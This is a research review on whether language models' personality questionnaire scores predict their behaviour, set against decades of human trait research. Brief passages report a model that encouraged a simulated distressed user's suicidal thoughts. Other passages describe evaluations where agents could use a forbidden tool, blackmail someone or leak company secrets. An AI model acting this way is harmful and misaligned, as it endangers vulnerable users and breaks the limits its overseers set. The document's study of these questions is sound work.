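# Do psychological trait profiles of language models predict biased decisions and harmful actions?

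## What does it mean to say that a language model has a psychological trait?

In psychology, a trait is a tendency to respond in a similar way across many situations. A conscientious person, for example, keeps appointments, finishes reports and pays bills on time. Psychologists usually measure traits with questionnaires, and researchers now give the same questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some researchers treat the resulting scores as a sign of how a model will decide and act. If they are right, just a few hundred questions could help people predict whether a model would rank job applicants unfairly or do damage when given real tools.

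A language model is a neural network that computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, P(x_t | x_<t) = f(x_<t; θ), where x_t is the token at position t, x_<t is the sequence of tokens before it, and θ is the network's adjustable numbers. It generates text by picking a token from this distribution, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust θ until the network predicts the next token well across a vast collection of books, articles and websites. The result, a base model, continues any text plausibly but has no particular tendency to be helpful. In post-training, which includes instruction tuning, developers train it further on example conversations and human feedback until it responds to requests as an assistant would. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues,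 2025) notes that most public models have gone through both stages. Most personality research therefore tests such models.

### Putting a questionnaire to a model

A questionnaire consists of items, usually short statements that the respondent rates. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave such items to 18 models. One of their prompts opened with a few lines of biography (an animal shelter worker who likes mushroom ravioli) and told the model to respond in keeping with them. The prompt then gave the item "I value cooperation over competition" and asked the model to rate how accurately it "describes you", from 1 for very inaccurate to 5 for very accurate. The researchers ranked the five options by the probability the model assigned to each number as the next token, rather than having it write a reply. They presented each item separately,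 so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

Researchers score a model's answers the same way they score a person's. For each trait, they reverse the answers to items worded in the opposite direction (on a five-point scale, a 2 becomes a 4), then average the answers to all the items on that trait. The main questionnaire in that study, the IPIP-NEO, has 300 items on the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The five scores make up a trait profile.

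Agreeableness, values and attitudes are psychological constructs, which researchers infer from answers or behaviour because nobody can observe them directly. A self-report is what a person or model says about itself, usually by rating statements, and it can be good or bad in two separate ways.

Reliability is how consistent a test's scores are across items or repetitions. Cronbach's alpha is the usual measure of consistency across items. For k items with an average correlation of r̄ between them, its standardised form is α = k·r̄ / (1 + (k − 1)·r̄). Sixty items with an average correlation of only 0.1 have an alpha of 0.87, so a long questionnaire can have a high alpha even when its items have little in common.

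Predictive validity is how well a score predicts separately measured behaviour. Researchers usually express it as Pearson's correlation r, the covariance of score and behaviour divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Its square is the share of the variance in behaviour that a linear fit on the score explains, so if r is 0.3, the fit explains 9% of the variance.

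A questionnaire can give reliable scores for a model without predicting how the model behaves. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), eleven models answered a Big Five questionnaire in assigned personas, and the mean alphas for the five traits, 0.79 to 0.86, matched those of people. But the correlation between Big Five scores and behaviour was only about 0.06 to 0.07, so the scores explained less than 1% of the variation. Serapio-García and colleagues had warned that a model that answers consistently about agreeableness need not behave agreeably in other tasks. Their own test of "criterion validity" does not show whether it does, because it compared the personality scores with 11 other psychometric tests, and so mostly measured whether a model's self-reports agree with each other.

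### Three meanings of "bias"

Response bias is a tendency to answer towards one end of a scale, or to choose a particular labelled option, whatever the item says. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) attributes most of the differences between models' scores to this bias. It illustrates the bias with two neuroticism items, "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". A worrier accepts the first and rejects the second, while a respondent with a response bias accepts both or neither.

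Social bias is treating people unequally or describing them in stereotypes because of their group, as when a model ranks one of two otherwise identical résumés lower because of the applicant's name. Cognitive bias is a systematic departure from sound judgement and need not involve social groups. The standard example is anchoring, where an estimate moves towards the first number mentioned. Ye and colleagues group cognitive biases with reasoning and language abilities, separately from personality, values and attitudes.

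The claim that trait profiles bias decisions can mean at least two things. A profile might be associated with discrimination or with poor judgement, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Response bias is a separate problem, because it can make a model appear to have a profile it does not have.

### The claim and its premises

*AI Psychometrics* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models acquire traits, "metaphorically speaking", from their training text, which contains "sediments" of the personalities, values, beliefs and prejudices of the countless people who wrote it. According to the paper, these traits may influence a model's outputs when people use it to screen résumés or monitor social media, and questionnaires should be able to reveal them.

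Pellert and colleagues' demonstrations used models related to BERT, an older design. The researchers had these models judge whether one sentence follows from another, so a model's "answer" was the probability that an item implied each option on the scale. Six English-language models had similar Big Five scores, which were high for agreeableness and extraversion and low for neuroticism. Most also scored low on the Dark Triad of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, and on sadism, which the questionnaire adds as a fourth trait. None of the demonstrations tested whether a model's scores were related to its decisions. The researchers write that several of their assumptions are still untested and that the link to behaviour needs more research.

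Taken apart, the claim needs four things to be true:

1. Training leaves trait-like regularities in a model.
2. Questionnaires can read them.
3. They persist from one task to another.
4. They push decisions in a harmful direction.

The easiest claim to accept is that training leaves regularities of some kind. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten models rate more than 100,000 words on scales such as morality and emotional arousal, producing about 75 million ratings. They split the variation into what the models agree on, each model's general leaning up or down the scale (a response bias), each model's deviations on particular words, and noise. The word-specific deviations made up 16.9% of the variation on average, from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for how masculine or feminine it is. So models differ in ways that a response bias cannot produce. But ratings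 of single words capture much less than a personality, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences predict anything a model does.

A questionnaire written for people can miss real regularities in a language model. Meyer and colleagues point out that an item such as "I like to go to parties" presupposes a body and a social life. More encouragingly, in *Assessment and manipulation of latent constructs in pre-trained language models*, Reuben, Slobodin and colleagues (2025) reworded mental health questionnaires for 88 public models and found that constructs such as anxiety and depression correlated much as they do in people. We would expect this pattern if the questionnaires measured something real, but also if the models had learned from human text which statements about anxiety and depression go together.

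Persistence is more doubtful. Ye and colleagues list several models whose apparent traits shift with the topic of conversation and the instructions they receive. Even in Pellert's demonstrations, one multilingual model scored as more agreeable in English than in German. *EigenBench* (2025), which presents a method for comparing models' values, ran five models under each of five persona prompts, which are instructions to answer as a certain character (utilitarian, Taoist, corporate and so on, with one neutral). The prompt accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the underlying model for 21%. The paper concludes that models have dispositions that survive a change of prompt, and the 21% gives this some support. But because the two shares add up to 100%, the 21% presumably also includes cases where a prompt affects one model differently from another, which are hardly evidence of persistence.

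The premise about harm requires that a trait make decisions worse overall, not just that it reliably change them. Pellert and colleagues suggest that a model's attitude to risk might determine whether it consults unreliable sources. A cautious model might avoid such sources but also turn down harmless requests.

### Patterns and characters

These premises don't require a model to feel anything. Ye and colleagues use "construct" to mean a "synthetic behavioral manifestation" in a model, which is a systematic pattern of responses, and they make no claim about an inner state behind it. Some philosophers have a similar view of people. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses dispositionalism, the view that having a belief or desire means being disposed to act in certain ways, and behaviourism, the strict version that counts only dispositions to behave. By analogy, calling a model agreeable means that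 it concedes, helps and cooperates in a wide range of circumstances.

If agreeableness is only a pattern of behaviour, it cannot also cause that pattern, and a questionnaire answer is one more piece of behaviour. Traditional psychometrics assumes that a hidden trait causes both the answers and the conduct, so the answers should predict the conduct. Without that assumption, a profile is useful only if a model's ratings of statements happen to correlate with what it does elsewhere. People filling in a questionnaire can remember how they have behaved, but a model given one in a new conversation usually has no record of its past behaviour.

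A sharper objection is that a questionnaire may have no single respondent. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a model as a simulator that can play any number of characters without being committed to one in advance. They compare it to a game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly picks an object at the start, but a chatbot generates each answer to fit the ones before it. If the user regenerates the final reveal, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. They also say that the base model has no "true authentic voice". If so, a questionnaire would measure whichever character the prompt had called up. The short biographies in Serapio-García and colleagues' prompts fit this description fairly well.

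Shanahan and colleagues were writing chiefly about base models. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) agree that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters. But they argue that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and that this character's traits then largely determine how the system behaves. They are unsure how complete this account is. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) argues that a model's self, to the extent that it has one, is this character.

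There is some physical evidence for this. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three models playing up to 275 roles. The main dimension on which the roles differed had ghosts and bards at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other, and the models' default activity lay close to that second end. In the one model family where they could check, the base version had nearly the same dimensions, so post-training seems to set the model's position along dimensions that pretraining had already formed. Emotional conversations, and ones that pressed a model to reflect on its own workings, moved its activity away from the default position. In one such conversation with a simulated user in distress, the model ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts.

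The role-play objection therefore still holds in a weaker form. A profile can describe the Assistant under ordinary conditions and stop applying when a conversation brings out another character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) partly allows for this. It defines a persona as the set of characteristics that persist across one speaker's texts, and holds that persona and situation together predict behaviour, so a trait score is not enough without the situation. Harm is just as real when the model is playing a part. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the difference between doing something and merely playing a part starts to look moot once the software can send email.

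### Four kinds of test

Studies of traits and behaviour in language models use four designs that are easy to confuse.

Some studies compare models with one another. Meyer and colleagues treat each of 56 models as one respondent, as a psychologist would treat 56 people. Researchers can then test whether a trait score predicts behavior by checking whether models with higher scores behave differently. Even 56 models is a small sample for this test, and the models also differ in size and maker, so a correlation may have nothing to do with the trait. Meyer and colleagues say that what should count as an individual model is an open question.

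Other studies compare one model across personas, across tasks, or between a questionnaire in one conversation and a task in another. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, several models often deferred to the user's opinion when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, but held back when their self-ratings were still visible in the same conversation. Agreement between self-ratings and behavior within one conversation may therefore show only that a model keeps its text consistent.

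Researchers can also change a trait and look for an effect. They can do this through the prompt, as in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025), which built its personas from a list of 104 pairs of trait adjectives. They can also train the model further, or steer it by altering its internal activity while it runs, as Lu and colleagues did. This is the only one of the four designs that directly tests cause and effect, but it does not show that an unaltered model's score predicts anything. If every model on the market were equally agreeable, for example, making one hostile might drastically change its decisions, but agreeableness scores could not be used to distinguish the unaltered models. Conversely, a score may predict behaviour only because both depend on something else, such as how a developer trained the model.

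Finally, researchers can ask a model to predict its own behavior instead of measuring its traits. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares these predictions with what models did in nine evaluations. In one, an agent under mounting pressure can use a forbidden tool that works as well as the permitted one. Another puts models in scenarios that invite blackmail or the leaking of company secrets. A correct prediction would help anyone deciding whether to deploy a model, but it would not show that the model has a personality, because the model might predict its own rate of blackmail from descriptions of similar experiments in its training text. An incorrect prediction would not rule out a trait either, since a model with a perfectly stable trait might describe it very badly.

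## How well do traits predict what people do?

A correlation between a model's trait scores and its behaviour means little without a benchmark, and the natural one is people. Their trait scores predict any single act only weakly, and psychologists argued for years about the implications.

### Mischel's challenge

The argument over how well traits predict behaviour began with *Personality and Assessment*, a 1968 book by the psychologist Walter Mischel. He reviewed studies that compared questionnaire scores with behaviour and kept finding correlations between 0.20 and 0.30, which means that a trait score explains 4% to 9% of the variance in the behaviour. Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, quotes Mischel calling a correlation of this size the "personality coefficient". Mischel left out comparisons of one questionnaire with another, which often give much higher correlations.

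Since Hartshorne and May's studies of schoolchildren in 1928, psychologists had assumed that people keep roughly the same rank order across situations, so that the most conscientious child in one setting would be among the most conscientious in others. Some four decades after his review, Mischel wrote that researchers "had been looking in the wrong places". According to W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook account, critics of traits claimed that correlations between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in another, like those between questionnaires and behaviour, seldom exceed 0.30, or 0.40 at most.

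Whether 0.30 is small depends on the comparison. Funder points out that some of the best-known experiments on the power of situations have effects of about this size. A correlation of 0.30 also allows better guesses than one might expect from the 9% of variance it explains. If half of people do something and half count as high scorers, guesses based on the score are right 65% of the time at a correlation of 0.30 and 70% at 0.40, compared with 50% for random guesses. If behaviour has many causes, no single cause can predict it much better than this. When ten independent causes contribute equally to an act, for example, each explains a tenth of the variance and so has a correlation of √0.1, or about 0.32, with the act.

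Funder considers the dispute over whether traits matter settled, because trait scores predict behaviour in the laboratory and important outcomes in people's lives.

### Averaging over many acts

Another reply to Mischel was that one act is a poor measure of how somebody behaves. A punctual person may arrive late because of a road accident, but such chance effects tend to cancel out over many occasions. *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* cites Jaccard, who showed in 1974 that averages over several acts are much more predictable than single acts, and Epstein, who showed in 1979 that a measure of behaviour becomes more reliable as researchers average more occasions.

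The size of the gain follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a trait correlates r with each of k acts, and that the acts have an average correlation of r̄ with each other. Put the trait and all the acts on scales with a variance of 1. The covariance between the trait and the sum of the acts is then k·r, and the variance of the sum is k + k(k − 1)·r̄. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of the sum gives the trait's correlation with the sum, which is also its correlation with the mean:

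R = r·√k / √(1 + (k − 1)·r̄)

With r = 0.20, r̄ = 0.10 and 20 acts, R = 0.20 × 4.47 / √2.9, or about 0.53. With the same people and questionnaire, the explained variance rises from 4% for one act to 28% for 20 acts combined.

The gain depends heavily on how much the acts resemble each other. For a trait that correlates 0.20 with each act, the formula gives:

| Number of acts averaged | Acts correlate 0.10 | Acts correlate 0.30 | Acts correlate 0.80 |
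| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

When acts are nearly identical, a hundred of them contain little more information than one. And if the trait doesn't correlate with any of the single acts, averaging them won't create a correlation.

Aggregation doesn't fully answer Mischel's objection, because a score that predicts someone's average behavior is still a poor guide to what they will do on one occasion. Such a score is useful to an employer who cares about punctuality over a year, but much less useful to someone worried about a single disastrous act.

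Averages also hide how one person's behaviour varies between situations. Funder's example is Mary, who is dominant at work but not at home, so her average dominance describes her badly in both places. Mischel later proposed describing people through such "if... then" patterns, but these are harder to measure than averages. In a 2008 study that Funder cites, people's average levels of various behaviours had a stability of around 0.80, compared with only about 0.30 for their individual patterns across situations.

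### Asking about one particular act

Researchers can also change the question they ask instead of the behaviour they measure. Attitude researchers began doing this after a disappointment much like Mischel's, when a 1969 review by Wicker concluded that attitudes probably do not predict behaviour. In *From Attitudes to Behaviour*, Armitage and Christian describe how this apparent gap led researchers to check whether their measures corresponded to the behaviour, and to treat intention as the step between an attitude and an act.

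The best-known work is the psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour. According to the theory, three things shape a person's intention to do something, such as go for a run three times next week: their attitude (whether they think it would be good), the subjective norm (whether people who matter to them would approve) and perceived behavioural control (how easy they expect it to be). The intention then leads to the act. Perceived control is also linked directly to behaviour, since something can stop people from doing what they fully intended.

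Questions in this tradition specify a target, an action, a context and a time. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* adapts the theory to models. It contrasts a broad item, "I see myself as someone who is cautious", with one about intending to flip cards carefully in a particular card game.

*Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour* (Armitage and Conner, 2001) pooled 185 independent tests of the theory published up to the end of 1997. It counted only behaviour measured after the questionnaire, so that no one's stated "intention" was a description of past behaviour. Across 48 tests, intention correlated 0.47 with behaviour, which explains 22% of the variance in behaviour. Intention and perceived control together explained 27%.

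Comparing this 0.47 with Mischel's 0.20 to 0.30 probably overstates the advantage of specific questions, because Mischel excluded questionnaire measures of behaviour and Armitage and Conner did not. Of the 63 tests in which they used intention and control to predict later behaviour, 44 relied on people's own reports of what they had done. The combined correlation was 0.55 in those tests and 0.44 in the 19 where researchers observed the behaviour or took it from records. Intention alone therefore probably correlates with observed behaviour at no more than about 0.44. Armitage and Conner also included only published studies, which may favour positive results, and the correlations varied considerably between studies.

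Self-reports can be badly wrong when the behaviour is embarrassing or illegal. Armitage and Conner describe a 1988 study in which Hessing, Elffers and Weigel compared the tax evasion people admitted to with the evasion shown in official documents. People's attitudes and their sense of social pressure correlated with the evasion they admitted to but not with the documented evasion, even though the researchers had taken great care to keep respondents anonymous.

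Asking people what they *will* do might predict their behaviour better than asking what they intend to do, because they can allow for obstacles and competing plans. An earlier review by Sheppard, Hartwick and Warshaw found correlations with behaviour of 0.57 for self-predictions and 0.49 for intentions. Armitage and Conner found no such advantage when they combined each measure with perceived control. The correlations were then 0.54 for self-predictions and 0.57 for intentions, though only eight tests had used a pure measure of intention.

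Specific questions explain little. Funder gives the example of someone who dominates business meetings. Saying that this person tends to dominate business meetings adds little. A broad trait such as extraversion leads to predictions that are interesting because they could be false, for instance that the person will like loud music. Someone who wants only a forecast may not need an explanation. But a question about one act covers only that act, so the person asking has to know in advance what to worry about.

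### Dark traits and antisocial conduct

Cerulli, Tessa and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity*, summarise earlier research on how the Dark Triad traits and sadism relate to trolling, cyberbullying and similar conduct online. In most of those studies, psychopathy had the strongest and most consistent association with misbehaviour, followed by Machiavellianism and sadism, while narcissism had the weakest. Cerulli and colleagues add that few studies have directly compared validated trait scores with the toxic content people produce.

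Laboratory tasks can measure behavior without relying on self-reports. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, gave 318 people a 27-item Dark Triad questionnaire, gambling games, 20 moral dilemmas and a deception task. In three rounds of the deception task, participants could earn more by lying at another player's expense. The three traits were associated with different patterns of moral reasoning and deception. "Affective dissonance", such as feeling joy at someone else's pain, connected the traits most closely, but that score came from another questionnaire. The regressions also predicted trait scores from the tasks and other questionnaires, so they do not directly measure how well a trait score predicts lying. In addition, three opportunities to lie are too few to give a reliable average for each person.

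*People who post hateful comments online* (Ellwood, 2021) adds evidence from real conduct. It describes a study in which people who had posted hate comments during the 2018 Winter Olympics scored high on psychopathy, but not on the other two Dark Triad traits. The study measured traits in people already known to have posted hate comments, whereas prediction means estimating how likely people with a trait are to post them. Suppose that 1% of users post hate comments, and that 45% of those who do are high in psychopathy, compared with 15% of all users. Despite this strong association, only 3% of high scorers would post hate comments (0.45 × 0.01 / 0.15), so selecting users by this trait would mostly identify people who don't.

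Cerulli and colleagues tested whether people's traits predicted their behaviour on the discussion site Reddit. Their final sample was 114 American users who agreed to link their accounts, with 56,892 comments, or about 499 each. Participants completed a 42-item questionnaire on four dark traits: a calculating form of psychopathy, sadistic cruelty, grandiose entitlement and rage at being denied recognition. They also completed a trolling scale and answered a few questions about their social media use. An automatic classifier then rated each comment's toxicity from 0 to 1.

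People who scored higher on psychopathy and trolling said they made uncivil comments more often, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.37 between their scores and their answers to a single question. But none of the four dark traits correlated significantly with the toxicity of people's actual comments once the researchers corrected for the number of tests (correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.18). Low reliability doesn't explain this result, since the questionnaire's alphas were between 0.79 and 0.93.

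The single question about making uncivil comments predicted toxicity better than the 42 items did, correlating 0.34 with the median toxicity of a person's comments. A question about being the *target* of incivility did almost as well, at 0.32. *The link between dark personality traits and online toxicity is more nuanced* (Hedrih, 2026), a news report for the psychology site PsyPost, suggests that people who meet hostility respond in kind. Hostile people could also attract hostility, and the correlation doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

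The study does not rule out an effect of dark traits. With 114 people and so many tests, it could reliably detect only correlations of roughly 0.3 or more, so it could easily have missed a true correlation of the size Mischel described. Few participants had high scores (only 13 counted as high on sadistic cruelty), and a classifier for rude language may miss people who manipulate others politely.

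Averaging over 499 comments should have strengthened the correlation between trait and toxicity. If a trait correlated 0.20 with the toxicity of each comment, and the comments correlated 0.10 with each other, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.63 with the average. The study would almost certainly have detected that. The observed correlation for sadistic cruelty was 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.32 for a sample of this size. Either the trait's correlation with the toxicity of a single comment is much weaker than 0.20, or each person's comments are too similar in toxicity for averaging to raise the correlation much.

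### A fair test for a language model

If researchers correlate language models' scores on a broad trait with their behavior on a single task and find 0.06, they should compare that with the usual figure for people, about 0.20, rather than the 0.47 for intentions. To test a broad trait fairly, they need to average over many different acts in situations where the trait ought to matter. Averaging 20 replies to the same prompt would help little, because the replies will probably be similar.

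Researchers concerned with one particular decision should ask the model about that decision. In either case, researchers need to observe what the model does, because a second questionnaire about its conduct would have the same problem that Hessing and colleagues found with tax evasion.

The number of respondents also matters. A study needs about 194 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20 at the usual 5% significance level. Meyer and colleagues' study had 56 models, so the smallest correlation it had the same chance of detecting is about 0.37. Most correlations between a broad trait and a single act in people are smaller than that.

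## What do personality tests of language models measure?

Researchers have been giving personality tests to language models since the days of GPT-3, released in 2020, and have published many trait profiles. Whether such a profile predicts behaviour depends partly on what produced the scores. A score can come from a lasting tendency of the model, the wording of the test items, or the model's reaction to being tested.

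### Profiles reported so far

*Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) describes an early study in which Li and colleagues gave the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item questionnaire, to GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The results looked worrying because scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism were elevated, even in models that developers had tuned to follow instructions. All four models are now several generations old.

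Language models' Big Five results are usually more flattering. Körner, Osterholz and Egloff gave German questionnaires and open questions to 70 people and seven models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.5, and questioned each model ten times. According to *Chatbots with personality?*, Mainz University's November 2026 summary of the study, the models described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did. The models' profiles were also fairly consistent across rounds.

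Recent Dark Triad scores look rather ordinary by comparison with the early ones. Kratzke, Beuter and Janneck (2026), in *Lighting the Dark Side of the Model*, gave the Short Dark Triad to 12 models, asked each item 100 times and compared the average ratings with those of 998 people:

| Trait (1 to 5) | People | Models | Difference in human standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machiavellianism | 3.20 | 2.81 | −0.67 |
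| Narcissism | 2.83 | 3.13 | +0.57 |
| Psychopathy | 2.16 | 2.26 | +0.16 |

These models were not quite in their default state, because the prompt told them to answer as a "human".

EuroLLM 22B had the highest psychopathy score of the 12 models in this study, averaging 2.80 over 17 personas. It was also the least consistent. Its most common answer to an item made up only 57% of its replies on average, compared with 93% for Mistral Medium. A model that picked answers at random would average 3 on every trait, which for psychopathy is 1.4 standard deviations above the human mean. EuroLLM's high score may therefore come from erratic answers and have little to do with callousness.

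Popa and colleagues measured the same three traits with TRAIT, a test that describes about 1,000 everyday situations per trait and offers four responses to each, two of which fit a person high in the trait. The score is the share of high-trait choices. Across seven models, Machiavellianism had the highest median and psychopathy the lowest, with most psychopathy scores close to zero. Li and colleagues also found language models unusually Machiavellian, but Kratzke and colleagues found them less Machiavellian than people. The studies used different models and scales, which could explain the disagreement, but we can't tell from these results how Machiavellian a given model is.

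### The case for valid scores

The main evidence that scores can be meaningful comes from Serapio-García and colleagues, whose work also appeared in a journal in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. They made 1,250 versions of each test by combining 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer options. They then treated a model's answers to each version as those of a separate respondent.

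They then checked whether two Big Five questionnaires, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory, agreed. If both measure extraversion, the versions of the prompt that produce a high extraversion score on one should also produce a high score on the other. Psychologists call this convergent validity. The correlation between the two scores for the same trait should also be clearly higher than the correlations between different traits, which is called discriminant validity. The researchers required an average difference of at least 0.40.

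All six base models failed, with convergent correlations between −0.01 and 0.05. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, the correlations ranged from 0.28 for a small Mistral model to 0.90 for GPT-4o and Google's Flan-PaLM 540B. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family. Five of the 12 reached the margin of 0.40.

Even in the models with good results, scores on different traits were more strongly correlated than in people, where the Big Five are only weakly correlated. The average size of the correlation between different traits, calculated by subtracting the margin from the convergent correlation, was 0.42 for GPT-4o and 0.56 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A prompt that raised one of GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores therefore tended to move the others a good deal too.

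All the variation in this study came from the prompts. A high convergent correlation means that a biography or phrasing that makes GPT-4o sound outgoing on one questionnaire also makes it sound outgoing on another. This is good evidence that the model can play a character consistently, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4o is more outgoing than Llama 2. To compare models, researchers have to treat each one as a single respondent.

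### Separating a trait from a response bias

Meyer and colleagues did this with 56 instruction-tuned models. Of these, 46 were open, meaning anyone can download them, and ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. They used 29 instruments, counting each single-trait scale or task as one. Five were the Big Five scales of the IPIP-NEO. The other 24 measured willingness to take risks, using either questionnaires or tasks such as choosing between lotteries. In the main condition, they presented each item in a new conversation.

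Their analysis rests on an equation for a single answer. With T for the trait, it reads:

x_ij = m + k_j·(T_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

Here x_ij is the rating that model i gives to item j, and m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5). T_i is the model's level of the trait. The sign k_j is +1 for a forward item ("I worry about things" for neuroticism) and −1 for a reverse item, which is worded in the opposite direction ("I keep my cool"). The model's response bias, b_i, is positive if the model tends to agree and negative if it tends to disagree, and ε_ij is noise.

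Over many items the noise averages out. A model's mean rating of the forward items, F, and its mean rating of the reverse items, R, are then:

F = T + b

R = 2m − T + b

A higher trait raises F and lowers R, whereas a higher response bias raises both. Half the difference between the two means therefore depends only on the trait, and half their sum only on the bias:

T = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

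Suppose a model gives the forward neuroticism items an average rating of 4.0 and the reverse items 3.6. Its trait estimate is 3 + (4.0 − 3.6)/2 = 3.2, and its bias is (4.0 + 3.6)/2 − 3 = 0.8. The model is barely more neurotic than the midpoint but has a strong tendency to agree. The table compares it with three other imaginary respondents:

| Respondent | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Trait | Bias |
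| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model above | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| A worrier with no bias | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| A model that always answers 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| A model that tends to disagree | 2.4 | 2.0 | 3.2 | −0.8 |

A questionnaire with only forward items would give the first three the same neuroticism score, 4.0, and would make the last one look much calmer than the first, although their trait estimates are equal. Choices between lotteries can have the same problem. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that prefers the letter B appears to seek risk, so researchers need to label the risky option A in half of the problems.

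To measure how much of the variation *between* respondents comes from bias, Meyer and colleagues looked at the correlation ρ between F and R. If trait and bias are independent and there is little noise, F and R each have a variance of σ_T² + σ_b² across respondents, and their covariance is σ_b² − σ_T². It follows that:

ρ = (σ_b² − σ_T²) / (σ_b² + σ_T²)

share of bias = σ_b² / (σ_T² + σ_b²) = (1 + ρ)/2

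The share is 0% when respondents differ only in the trait (ρ = −1) and 100% when they differ only in bias (ρ = 1).

Among 20,993 people, the correlation ρ between ratings of oppositely worded items was between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five traits, as we would expect if people answer based on what the items say. Among the 56 models, ρ was between 0.61 and 0.81. Models that gave high ratings to "I worry about things" also tended to give high ratings to "I keep my cool". Response bias therefore accounts for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people.

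Five of the models gave the same number for all 300 items. Without them, the correlations are still between 0.55 and 0.74, so the share of bias is roughly 78% to 87%. Restricting the analysis to reverse items without negation also hardly changed the correlations, although many reverse items contain a "not" and language models have trouble with negation.

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) had already found this kind of bias in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. It compared the models with about a million people and found that the models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. Its measure of "agree bias" is exactly twice Meyer's b. In Meyer's units, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each had a bias of 0.75, close to the worked example. GPT-4 had a bias of 0.3, which was still larger than that of 89%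 of the people.

Some models in Meyer's panel are biased towards agreement and others towards disagreement. Meyer and colleagues don't know why. Post-training rewards models for being agreeable to users, but this doesn't seem to explain the bias, because a general habit of pleasing the user should push all the models in the same direction.

Response bias can also make a questionnaire look reliable. A model that tends to agree gives higher ratings to all forward items, so these items correlate across models even if the models don't differ in the trait. On instruments with few or no reverse items, the models' answers had an average inter-item correlation of 0.61 and alphas of 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, where about half the items are reversed, the average correlation was close to zero, and one behavioural task had an alpha of −0.52. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse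 items correlated at −0.95 with the average inter-item correlation, compared with −0.41 in people. The pattern held in all ten ways of presenting the questions that the researchers tried.

This is a serious problem for Dark Triad scores. Only five of the 27 items in the Short Dark Triad are reverse items, and none of them concerns Machiavellianism. A model's Machiavellianism score is therefore T + b, and nobody can tell from the answers how much of it is bias.

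### Which conclusions survive

More capable models have less response bias, though the evidence for this is limited. Among the open models, which had between 1 and 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), bias declined only slightly with size. The correlations were between −0.14 and −0.25, and none was statistically significant. On the instruments that allowed the comparison, the proprietary models had an average bias of 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the open models and 0.09 for the average person. The proprietary models' bias was no larger than the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

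Ten models are too few to support separate conclusions. The researchers tested them in April and May 2026, and stronger models have come out since. The figure of 81% to 90% comes from a panel of mostly small open models, so it may not apply to the few frontier models that most people use.

A bigger limitation is that the figure describes only differences between models, so it doesn't capture a tendency that all models share. If all 56 models had an agreeableness of exactly 4.5, the trait variance would be zero and response bias would make up 100% of the variation between them, even though every model would be very agreeable.

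Meyer and colleagues also estimated each model's trait levels, which cluster around 3, the midpoint of the scale, on all five traits. A model that gives every item the same rating gets an estimate of exactly 3, and one that mostly ignores the items' content gets an estimate close to 3. In a panel with many such models, the clustering could easily hide a common profile among the more capable ones, even though it seems to count against a shared profile.

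Some direct evidence supports a common profile. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores. The researchers also compared base models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models and found that instruction tuning had systematically moved scores towards socially desirable traits. This comparison is more informative about shared tendencies than a correlation across models, because the two versions have the same architecture and pretraining.

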